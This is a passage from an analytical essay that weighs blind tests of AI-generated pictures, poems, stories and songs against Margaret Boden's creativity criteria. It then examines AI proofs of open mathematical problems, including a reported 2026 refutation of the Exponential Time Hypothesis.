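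1. He entered prompts at least 624 times, describing such things as the subject, tone, colours, composition and period style. Midjourney returned four candidate images each time.
2. He chose one and had Midjourney generate variations on it, then picked the version he found acceptable.
3. He enlarged it, corrected flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

The Copyright Office argued that the prompts were only ideas and that Midjourney had produced the image itself. The Office compared Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts. There was no evidence in the record that his first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, and each time he could only accept a whole image or try again. The Office accepted that his later editing added some creative authorship, and would have registered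 that part if he had excluded the rest. Allen maintained that the picture expressed his own idea, which he had refined more than 600 times.

As a party to the lawsuit, the Office had reason to play down Allen's part, and the law of authorship is not a theory of creativity. Still, both sides agreed that he had searched for a long time. Midjourney made four images per prompt, so he had about 2,500 to choose from before he asked for variations. The students' rating of 3.9 is therefore good evidence that a determined person with Midjourney can make a picture people like, but much weaker evidence about the pictures Midjourney makes when nobody is choosing among them.

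*Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding a person's idea to an image model's prompt. The researchers gave 27 visual artists and 26 other people abstract shapes to develop into drawings. They gave the same shapes to Stable Diffusion XL, an image model they had trained further on the participants' drawings. Half of the AI's drawings were made with only a basic prompt, and the rest with a prompt that also included a participant's idea. Then 255 raters, who did not know where the drawings came from, scored 1,000 of them for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity.

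The artists' drawings scored highest, and those the AI made from the basic prompt scored lowest. When the prompt included a human idea, the AI's overall score came close to that of the non-artists, but its drawings still scored significantly lower than theirs on originality, aesthetics and curiosity. This model therefore failed the comparable-value criterion against artists, and came close to meeting it against non-artists only when a person had supplied the idea.

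### Who chose the pictures

Gajewska took her DALL-E 2 pictures from OpenAI's posts on Instagram and Twitter to get high-quality images free of errors, and to keep her skill at writing prompts from affecting the result. A company posts its successes, so the study tested OpenAI's selection rather than DALL-E 2's usual output. This did not make the comparison lopsided, because the human artists had also chosen what to display.

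In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised 76 per cent of the AI photographs overall, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent. An experimenter could therefore make the same model's images seem almost undetectable or crude by choosing which ones to show.

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult images from Midjourney and mixed them with real photographs. The 165 participants were right 54 per cent of the time. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found a success rate of 62 per cent in a much larger online quiz, with about 287,000 judgements.

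People did far better in the experiment described in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which used portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, two of the leading systems when the researchers made the images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports accuracy of 80.4 per cent for the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.9 per cent for the Imagen 3 ones. The judges saw one portrait at a time, so people can sometimes recognise AI pictures shown singly, even those from recent models. However, these experiments asked whether a photograph was real, a standard that doesn't apply to paintings.

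### Larger blind tests of AI art

Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, repeated the paired format with a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 356 judges. The researchers used the model to generate 120 images based on six existing paintings, then kept one image for each painting, avoiding any with conspicuous flaws. The judges identified the AI version 54.9 per cent of the time, which is slightly better than guessing but statistically significant.

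As in Gajewska's study, accuracy varied widely between pairs. The judges correctly identified the AI version of Frans Hals's *The Merry Drinker* 86.2 per cent of the time, perhaps because its smooth face and hand contrasted with Hals's loose brushwork. But 67.4 per cent thought that Grant Wood's *American Gothic* was the AI picture. Huang and colleagues suggest that Wood's hard outlines and stiff, frontal figures match what people expect from a computer. Results for five of the six pairs differed significantly from chance. The judges could therefore still see differences between the AI pictures and the originals when they compared them side by side, but they often drew the wrong conclusion about which was which.

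Scores did not rise steadily with training in art. People with no art education scored 46.6 per cent, those with some scored 58.4 per cent and professionals scored 52.6 per cent. Only those with some art education did significantly better than chance. The AI pictures followed the originals' subjects, layouts and styles very closely, so the experiment tested how well the model could vary an existing painting, not whether it could compose an equally good one itself.

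A test with DALL-E 2 gives better evidence about value than Gajewska's four ratings. Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, paired 50 DALL-E 2 pictures with 50 lesser-known works by famous painters. They asked 127 people which picture in each pair they preferred, without mentioning AI, and asked 137 others which one a computer had generated. The first group preferred the AI pictures significantly more often than the human ones, and the second group identified the AI pictures significantly better than chance.

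The AI pictures that people liked most also tended to be the easiest to detect, with a correlation of 0.42 across the pairs. Something in them seems to have both pleased people and revealed that they were made by AI. Such pictures pass Boden's test only because it requires meeting just one of its two criteria. One limitation is that each image was only 200 pixels square, too small to show much brushwork or fine detail.

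The largest test took place in 2024 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, where more than 11,000 readers judged 50 pictures one at a time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers in *Beauty Is Human*. Readers were right 60.6 per cent of the time on average, which under the standard model would correspond to about 65 per cent if they had judged the pictures in pairs. They mistook 42 per cent of the AI pictures for human work and 37 per cent of the human pictures for AI work.

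The pictures were again a favourable selection. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* explains that the organiser excluded AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands, and mostly avoided DALL-E's recognisable house style. He also excluded human works with obvious signs of a human maker. Readers relied heavily on style, and most judged every Impressionist picture to be human except the one by Paul Gauguin, which was the only one a human had made.

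Some viewers did much better than average. Professional artists scored 66 per cent, and five people got 49 of the 50 right, which is almost impossible by guessing, even among 11,000 people. *Organic or Diffused* likewise found that 13 artists with experience of detecting AI images did very well, although they wrongly accused human artists more often than the best detection software did. As with CHORAL's hymn tunes, the result depends on who is judging. None of these tests of art used an image model released after 2024, so current models may be harder to detect.

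The blog's readers also named their favourite picture. AI had made 55.6 per cent of the favourites, slightly more than its 52 per cent share of the pictures. Even among the readers who most disliked AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture. This is strong evidence that people in a blind test value AI pictures about as much as human ones, at least when the pictures are carefully chosen.

Readers were more likely to think a person had made a picture if it was their favourite. Chen and colleagues put the difference at 22 percentage points, after adjusting for how human each picture looked to other readers and how readily each reader answered "human". The difference was about the same for AI favourites as for human ones. Of the readers whose favourite was an AI picture, 68 per cent believed a person had made it. They may have taken their enjoyment as a sign of a human artist, or they may have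 enjoyed the picture more because they already believed a person had made it. In the second case, some of the value they saw in the AI pictures depended on a mistake about who made them.

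## AI poems, stories and songs judged blind

From 2015 to 2018, the Neukom Institute for Computational Science at Dartmouth College held contests in which judges tried to distinguish sonnets, short stories and dance music made by programs from those made by people. According to Undark's *Can a Computer Be Creative?*, no program fooled a sonnet judge in 2016, and only one of the three story judges ever mistook a program's story for a person's.

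Music did better in the same year, when 39 per cent of the audience thought that a person had made the winning entry. That is more than the 30 per cent implied by Turing's forecast, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the audience recognised human dance music as human. There were also only eight entries in music, three in stories and two in sonnets. Dan Rockmore, the institute's director, called the sonnet an algorithm whose beauty lies in the choices. The programs could follow the form, so the judges presumably identified them by their choices.

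### ChatGPT's imitations of ten poets

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the opposite result for poetry. They took five short, fairly obscure poems by each of ten poets: Samuel Butler, Lord Byron, Geoffrey Chaucer, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Dorothea Lasky, Sylvia Plath, William Shakespeare and Walt Whitman. According to a critical reply by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced, however bad. The model was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI used when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. This was a harder test for the machine than most of the picture studies, which used carefully chosen AI images.

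Each of 1,634 people read ten poems, five by one poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and said which were which. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that they were right about 46 per cent of the time. The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*, adds that the five poems readers were least likely to attribute to a person were all by real poets.

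If all 16,340 judgements were independent, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average would run from about 45.4 to 46.6 per cent. The actual interval should be somewhat wider, because each reader made ten judgements. The score therefore differs slightly from chance.

The poems could be told apart, even though readers averaged near 50 per cent. Davis sorted them with a simple rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule was right for about 88 per cent of the human poems and about 88 per cent of ChatGPT's, and five of the six human poems it got wrong were Shakespeare's sonnets. Davis devised it after seeing the poems, which usually makes a rule look more accurate than it is, but it also correctly classed 85 per cent of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. He expected that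 readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind. Like Noll's colleagues, the readers had a usable clue but the wrong idea of what a computer would do.

### Why readers liked the imitations

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems, half of them ChatGPT's, on 14 qualities, including beauty, originality, rhythm and wit. A third of them knew nothing about who had written the poems, and on average this group rated ChatGPT's more highly.

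Porter and Machery suggested that ChatGPT's poems were simpler. Each one conveys a mood or theme plainly, so a reader with little time for poetry can understand and enjoy it. Such readers also expect to prefer human poetry, so they take enjoyment as a sign of a human author and confusion as a sign of a machine. This would explain both the ratings and the wrong guesses. It also fits the readers' comments, since they complained that a poem didn't make sense more often when a human had written it. Readers mistook Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" for AI work more often than any other poem, and one complained that it could not have come from someone with feelings.

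Davis accepts this explanation but thinks the choice of poets helped ChatGPT. Most of the ten never wrote for a mass audience, and he suggests that Longfellow, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better. The objection is fair because the experiment mostly compared easy imitations with difficult originals. A test with equally accessible human poems would show whether readers preferred ChatGPT's poems or just preferred poems they could understand.

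Davis also considers the real poems far better. He found hardly a single original thought, metaphor or phrase in ChatGPT's fifty poems, although he grants that someone might reasonably prefer a cheery, shallow poem. Readers made similar choices long before AI. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Davis quotes George Orwell, who wrote that the students gave plenty of praise to a piece of bombast by Alfred Noyes and a chilly reception to a magnificent sonnet by John Donne.

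Boden's comparable-value criterion depends only on how people see a work, so ChatGPT's poems met it for these readers. About 90 per cent of the people in the identification experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. Those with more experience were no better at spotting the imitations, but that result does not show which poems regular poetry readers would have preferred.

### Fiction by trained writers and tuned models

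Trained judges are harder to please than untrained ones. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which professional writers assessed stories with a set of creativity tests. Stories by language models passed a tenth to a third as many tests as stories by successful authors.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing with three models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experiment had three parts:

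1. The writers and the models received the same instructions: 20 sample passages by one of 50 acclaimed authors, a description of the author's style, and a detailed outline of the passage to write, in up to 450 words.
2. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on a narrower set of texts. They made 30 versions, each trained on the complete works of one living author, leaving out the passages that the writers had been asked to imitate.
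3. Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage without labels and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

| Readers | Type of model | Chose AI as better written | Chose AI as closer in style |
|---|---|---|---|
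| Trained writers | Given instructions only | 27% | 29% |
| General readers | Given instructions only | 57% | 51% |
| Trained writers | Tuned on one author | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | Tuned on one author | 70% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. For the trained writers' choice of the tuned models on style, the ratio is 8.16. It divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so if a share *p* of choices went to the AI, the ratio is (*p*/(1 − *p*))². A share of 74 per cent therefore gives a ratio of about 8, which could be misread as about eight choices in nine. The paper states the shares for the tuned models, and the same formula gives those for the others.

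Tuning changed the trained writers' verdict, apparently by removing habits they disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, recognised 97 per cent of the passages from untuned models but only 3 per cent of those from tuned ones. Before tuning, the trained writers tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like, partly because of their clichés, which general readers did not mind. The researchers never asked anyone which passage a machine had written, so the experiment tests Boden's comparable-value criterion and gives only indirect evidence on indistinguishability.

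The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the trained writers' agreement on writing quality was 0.41 before tuning and 0.67 after it. The general readers' agreement was 0.08 before and 0.12 after. As a group the general readers did favor AI, but any two of them would often have disagreed about a particular pair.

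*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same contest, with somewhat different figures. It reports that experts preferred the human work in 82.7 per cent of cases before the AI was tuned and the AI work in 62 per cent afterwards. In interviews, the expert writers said that learning they had preferred AI writing shook their confidence in their own taste.

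This is the strongest evidence that AI prose can meet the comparable-value criterion with expert judges, but the task suited the tuned models. The models had trained on everything an author had published, while the writers received 20 samples. The writers also had to imitate someone else's voice, so, as with Emmy, the test rewarded pastiche. There were only 30 tuned passages, one for each author, and all were based on outlines of passages that people had written. Still, the result did not depend on a few authors, because readers preferred the AI's writing for 28 of the 30.

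The results of other blind tests match the general readers' verdict. 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) describes an experiment at Villanova University in which 1,682 readers judged three human stories and three that AI had generated from them. CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) reports that readers found the ChatGPT stories more engaging. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories on 11 qualities. The ratings differed significantly on only two, elaboration and authenticity, and the AI stories scored higher on both.

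The *New York Times* ran a much larger but weaker test in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took it and that 54 per cent preferred the AI passages. A blogger pointed out in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude had picked the human passages it would be compared with, then written its own version of each. FlowingData adds that the passages were short and isolated, so a writer did not have to stay coherent for long.

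### Songs

A song generator produces a finished recording, with singing and production as well as a composition, so listeners have more to judge than they did with Emmy's piano pieces. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, warn that inexperienced listeners may confuse the quality of the recording with that of the music. They also found that researchers' methods differ so much that results are essentially impossible to compare across studies.

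Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, played people pairs of songs, one by a human and one by Suno, a commercial service that generates songs from text. They used songs made by Suno's customers and controlled how similar the two songs in each pair were. Listeners identified the AI song more reliably when the songs were alike, probably because differences in genre or tempo did not distract them from signs of AI. They said they relied mostly on the voice and on technical flaws. A test that pairs a folk ballad with an AI dance track may therefore underestimate how well people can recognize AI songs.

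In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners heard pairs of songs and chose the one that sounded more realistic. The researchers ranked the sources with Elo scores, which are used in chess to estimate strength from wins and losses. Several AI sources, including versions of the generators Udio and Riffusion, ranked above human songs. This suggests that the AI songs were convincing as recordings, but a listener can find a song realistic without thinking it is good.

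*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) cites a survey by the streaming company Deezer and the pollster Ipsos under the headline that AI fools 97 per cent of music fans. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes count as being fooled. Someone who guesses at random about five songs has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong, even though they will get half right on average.

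### What a label changes

Porter and Machery divided the other two-thirds of the people in their rating experiment into two groups. They told one group that people had written all the poems and the other that AI had, but both groups read a mixture of human and AI poems. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, any systematic difference between the groups' ratings must come from what they were told.

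The group that expected AI poems rated poems lower on 13 of the 14 qualities, whether a person or ChatGPT wrote them. This is a label effect, a change in a work's rating caused by telling judges who or what made it. The 14 qualities included rhythm and sound, so the label must have lowered the ratings for at least one of these. An author's identity cannot change how a poem sounds, so that part of the effect looks like bias.

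The experiment does not show which poems readers would rate higher if they knew who wrote each one. Everyone in a group was told the same thing about all ten poems, so nobody compared a poem labelled as Dickinson's with one labelled as ChatGPT's. An informed test of the comparable-value criterion would need that comparison. The label effect might cancel out ChatGPT's advantage or leave some of it.

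Labelling a work as machine-made can also improve its ratings. Colton and colleagues entered two games by their game-designing program ANGELINA in a 2013 contest with 780 entries. They disclosed that software had made one game and hid the origin of the other. The labelled game came 180th for mood and 282nd for innovation, while the unlabelled game came 479th and 525th. The games were different, so the comparison was not controlled. But the researchers saw nothing especially innovative in the labelled game, and some reviewers said they were giving credit for the program behind it.

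Pease and Colton argue that a blind test hides information that people need in order to judge creativity. Their example comes from an essay about the poetry magazine *Anon*, whose reviewers did not know who had written the submissions. A reviewer would have admired a poem about childbirth more if it had been written by a man than by a mother. Pease and Colton reason that a man would have had to imagine what a mother could remember, so the author's identity is evidence of how much imagination the poem took. One could still call the preference unfair to mothers, since the words are the same, and hiding the name would then remove a bias.

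Whether judges should know who wrote a poem depends on what they are assessing. The author's name is mostly a distraction when they are judging how well the poem reads. To judge how creative the poet was, they need to know what the poet had to work with, because Boden's P-creativity requires an idea to be new to the mind that produced it. A language model has never given birth, for example, but it has trained on many accounts by people who have. Knowing that a model wrote a poem about childbirth therefore does not settle whether the poem's insights were imagined or borrowed.

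Hiding a poem's author can change how well people read it. Colton and colleagues point out that a reader who works at a difficult poem by an intelligent person has some chance of finding what the poet meant. A reader who suspects that a machine put the words together has less reason to try. Porter and Machery's participants knew that some of the poems might be ChatGPT's, so they may have given up on Eliot sooner than if his name had been on the page. If so, the blind test introduced a new bias while removing the one that comes from knowing the author.

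### Copying and sameness

A reader who judges one or two works at a time can't tell whether a program has copied them or has written the same thing for other people. Davis found three cases of copying among the fifty ChatGPT poems. One imitation of Chaucer consists of lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, one of Byron begins with his line about a woman who walks in beauty, and one of Dickinson opens with a whole stanza of hers. The experiment marked readers wrong if they said a person had written the Chaucer imitation, even though Chaucer had written its lines.

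*Creativity in AI*, a survey by Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024), lists studies showing that language models occasionally copy long stretches of their training text. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked their tuned models for this and found no verbatim copying. They also compared each passage with the author's original, using a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Identical texts score 1, and these passages scored between 0.16 and 0.23. The scores rule out wholesale copying of the original, but a passage could still borrow an image and reword it. According to Lerch and colleagues, copying is even harder to identify in music.

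A program that copies no one can still repeat itself. All five of ChatGPT's imitations of Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape". *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* summarises larger studies. One compared 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by humans and found that the models strongly favoured rhyme, four-line stanzas, a regular beat and the word "we", and used a narrow vocabulary. Another found that AI stories kept reusing the same plot elements, while human plots rarely recurred. A third found that larger models sometimes varied their work less than smaller ones.

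These comparisons are a little unfair to the models, because poems by a single author usually resemble one another more than poems by hundreds of authors do. Readers don't think less of Dickinson for having a consistent style. But a great many people use the same few models. If a program gives a thousand readers the same plot with different names, each reader can find it fresh, and blind ratings will be high. By Boden's definition, only the first of those stories could be H-creative.

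Tuning might increase variety, since thirty models, each trained on a different author, should differ from one another. But Chakrabarty and colleagues took only one passage from each model, which can't show whether a tuned model repeats itself.

### Boden's forecast about literature

In her 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center, Boden explained why she expected little of programs that combine ideas in language. She took the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, about the single man with a good fortune who must want a wife, and asked what Jane Austen had to know to write it and why it is funny. Putting that knowledge into a computer would "take forever", she wrote, and getting a program to originate the novel's countless one-off jokes "would in practice be impossible", though she thought it possible in principle.

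Boden was far too pessimistic about what programs could do with language. Language models now learn from text, so nobody has to put the knowledge in by hand. Fifteen years after her essay, trained writers preferred a tuned model's prose to their colleagues' more often than not.

Boden's example is still harder than anything in these tests. The passages were at most 450 words long, and nobody rated how funny they were. Mr Collins's proposal to Elizabeth, which she also mentioned, is funny partly because of what earlier chapters show about both of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that the models they tested could not balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without help, though they expected later models to manage it.

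Boden made a different prediction in the comments below her essay. She explained that there would "never be a human-level Shakespeare-reader", not that there would never be a computer Shakespeare. Blind tests of what programs write do not address this. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* gives some evidence, because a language model also rated the stories. It scored the human and AI stories significantly differently on all 11 qualities, whereas people saw a difference in two, so the model was evidently not judging the stories as those people did.

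That is weak support for Boden, since people disagree too. Chakrabarty's general readers hardly agreed with one another, and many of Porter and Machery's readers mistook Eliot's satire for machine-generated nonsense. Boden said she used "human-level" to mean a reader with a suitable linguistic and cultural background, which many people in these experiments did not have.

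## AI proofs of open problems in mathematics

Boden wrote her criteria for art, where people disagree about value and may rate a work lower because a machine made it. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, and its correctness doesn't depend on whether it looks like a person's work. Mathematics is therefore a good field for asking what producing valuable work, by itself, shows about a program's creativity. Bundy raised a version of this question in his 1994 commentary on Boden, long before AI models settled famous conjectures.

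### A theorem prover that worked by brute force

Bundy's example came from Larry Wos and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, who had used automated theorem provers to settle open conjectures. Their programs, AURA and later OTTER, started from the axioms of a theory and the conjecture, and repeatedly applied a standard rule of inference, guided by only a few simple heuristics. A search could generate millions of intermediate formulas. Most of the conjectures came from fields such as ternary Boolean algebra, where mathematicians had few intuitions about how to find a proof. Wos's group published some of the proofs in the mathematical literature.

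On Bundy's reading of Boden, the program's proof was "mere novelty", because the axioms and the rule define a conceptual space and the program only generated something new inside it. But a person who proves a conjecture that has defeated other mathematicians is also combining rules of inference in an existing theory, and we usually call such a proof real creativity. Boden did count exploring a conceptual space as creative, but it is hard to say how exploring a space differs from generating things in it.

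Bundy suggested that generating something from an existing space would count as creative if the space is large and complex and the new thing comes from a part that few people have explored. His example, from Boden's book, is Dickens's description of Scrooge, which puts seven adjectives before "sinner". English grammar had always allowed this, but writers had not made use of it.

Bundy thought complexity was a rather crude measure and also proposed a self-reflection requirement. Mathematicians think about what they are doing as they search for a proof. They try known methods and sometimes invent new ones, and their colleagues often admire a new method more than the theorem it proved. Bundy had tried to give his own programs something similar by having them reason about which methods were available and which suited the problem. Under his proposal, a program that generates formulas produces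 mere novelty unless it also reasons about its search, in which case it may be creative.

Bundy did not offer either requirement as a definition. He suspected that nobody could define creativity in purely computational terms, because people use the word for particular aspects of many different processes.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that can be pictured as a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

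Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a thousand for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for a few hundred. Researchers had found shortcuts, but the work still grew exponentially, and the hypothesis was that it always would. Siggy (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis in puzzles*, states this loosely as "Some puzzles require brute force to solve." More precisely, the hypothesis is that there is some constant *c* greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double this minimum.

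Both companies' models found algorithms that take roughly 2ʳⁿ steps, where *r* is a constant multiple of log log *n* / √(log *n*). As *n* grows, *r* approaches 0 and eventually falls below any fixed *c*, which disproves the hypothesis. But *r* shrinks very slowly. With the constant set to 1 and base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for 65,536 switches, about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ switches and about 0.05 for 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹.

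The constants make the algorithm useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version in OpenAI's paper with the best running time tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT requires too many extra variables.

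The result's value is therefore theoretical. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume this hypothesis or a stronger one, often to argue that another problem has no fast algorithm. Those papers' conclusions may still be true, but they need other support.

### What the model did alone

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input" (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's web page labels the text as primarily AI-generated and says people understand "some parts" of it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, and a team then spent ten days rewriting a "completely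 unreadable" first version. People had posed the question and built the models but did not supply the solution.

The 14 million tokens are some evidence against a brute-force search. Even with only two choices at each step, there would be nearly 17 million possible sequences of 24 steps, and this proof is far longer. Something must have guided the model towards promising steps, whereas OTTER had only a few simple rules to narrow its search. The guidance could have been reasoning about methods, as Bundy's self-reflection requirement specifies, or habits the model acquired in training, but the token count isn't enough to tell which.

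The result meets the complexity requirement more easily. The space of possible algorithms is enormous, and for 27 years nobody had found one that refuted the hypothesis.

### How people checked the proof

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean confirms that the steps prove the theorem stated in the file, but somebody still has to check that it is the right theorem. Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found it correct. Its bound on the running time is slightly weaker than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements, and Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the printed one. The Lean proofs counted computational steps on a theoretical model of a computer, so another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, used Claude agents to connect the proofs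 to a model of an ordinary computer.

A reader can therefore rely on the result after checking a short statement instead of the whole proof. Proofs that only people have checked are less reliable. Novaknown gives the example of László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it.

The proof checker Lean can verify that a theorem is correct, but no computer can check the value of a poem in this way. Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is interesting, though, and plenty of correct theorems are of no interest to anyone. OpenAI released 712 mathematics papers on 6 October alone, and readers can't use a computer check to find out which of them matter.

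### Problems that people valued beforehand

Mathematicians often say which results would matter before anyone has proved them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of its Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced a solution to one of them on 8 September 2026. A group of 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a quantity in the equations becomes infinite.

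An AI proof of an open problem is unusually good evidence for the comparable-value criterion. People rated poems lower when told that AI had written them. In contrast, the Clay institute declared the Navier–Stokes problem important a quarter of a century before anyone knew what would solve it, so the solver's identity could not have influenced that judgement. The judges also did not have to mistake the work for a person's.

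However, the institute valued solutions in general, and people can learn much more from one proof of a theorem than from another. Mathematicians also value the ideas in a proof, which are harder to assess and more relevant to whether its maker was creative.

### New ideas or known ones

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of those problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print, and called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Seven months later, according to Live in the Future (2026), Bloom signed a paper supporting a new OpenAI proof about another Erdős problem, the question of how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

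Bloom's two verdicts separate retrieval from discovery. A published solution can't be H-creative when a model finds it again. Mathematicians can search the literature to check whether a solution was already published, whereas readers had no way to tell that a machine was printing stored, unpublished poems. But a proof that nobody has published before may still consist of familiar ideas.

Specialists said more about the importance of the Exponential Time refutation than about its ideas. Holger Dell of the IT University of Copenhagen told *Science* that the refutation was "clearly" a major breakthrough. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that there was "no one who understands these papers". Both could be right, because the result's importance depends mainly on the theorem, while judging the ideas requires understanding the proof.

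Fortnow describes the same difference in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), with a story from his first year as a graduate student. His adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a difficult handwritten manuscript. He spent many hours checking it until he was satisfied with every step, but when Sipser asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow "had nothing". Lean can check the steps of a proof, as Fortnow did.

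People quickly began to extract the intuition. Within two days of the announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simplification. O'Donnell and Kintali had an easier task because they did not try to match the best running time, but their success still suggests that the original proof contained an idea that people could separate from the details, rather than just a long list of cases that happened to work out.

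Some evidence suggests that the idea combined existing ones. Besides work on satisfiability, the 92 references in Anthropic's paper include three works on the octonions (an eight-dimensional number system) and others on tensors (many-dimensional arrays of numbers). This is a surprising mixture for a paper about satisfiability, though citing a work doesn't prove that the argument depends on it. Two companies' models also reached the same running time on the same day, which would be less surprising if the ideas they combined were already in the literature.

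The proof could still be creative by Boden's standards. Combining familiar ideas is one of her three kinds of creativity, and she expected computers to have trouble recognising which combinations were worth making. Claude recognised such a combination if it saw that results from distant fields could be used on 3-SAT.

It is harder to call the proof transformational, because the model changed no rules of mathematics. The proof did surprise people in the way Boden associated with transformation, since hundreds of papers had assumed that such an algorithm could not exist. But Lean accepts the proof, so every step follows from existing rules. The same is true of any human proof translated into Lean, so if following existing rules made a proof "mere novelty", nearly all mathematics would be too. Bundy was right that the interesting differences between proofs are in the methods.

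### Creativity that doesn't look human

Pease and Colton object that imitation tests penalise recognisable styles of creativity, in animals as well as people. One of their examples is the bowerbird, which decorates the ground in front of its bower to attract a mate and has been known to use Snickers wrappers. They also suggest that the "A" in "AI" might stand for "alternative", and that researchers should build programs that make the most of a machine's own strengths.

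The Exponential Time refutation supports them. OpenAI's first version of the proof was unreadable, but the result was a breakthrough because of the theorem. If mathematicians had insisted on a proof that could pass for a person's, they might have rejected an important discovery because of how it was written. Fortnow points out that early versions of human proofs are often badly written too, so bad writing would not have been reliable evidence that the proof came from an AI.

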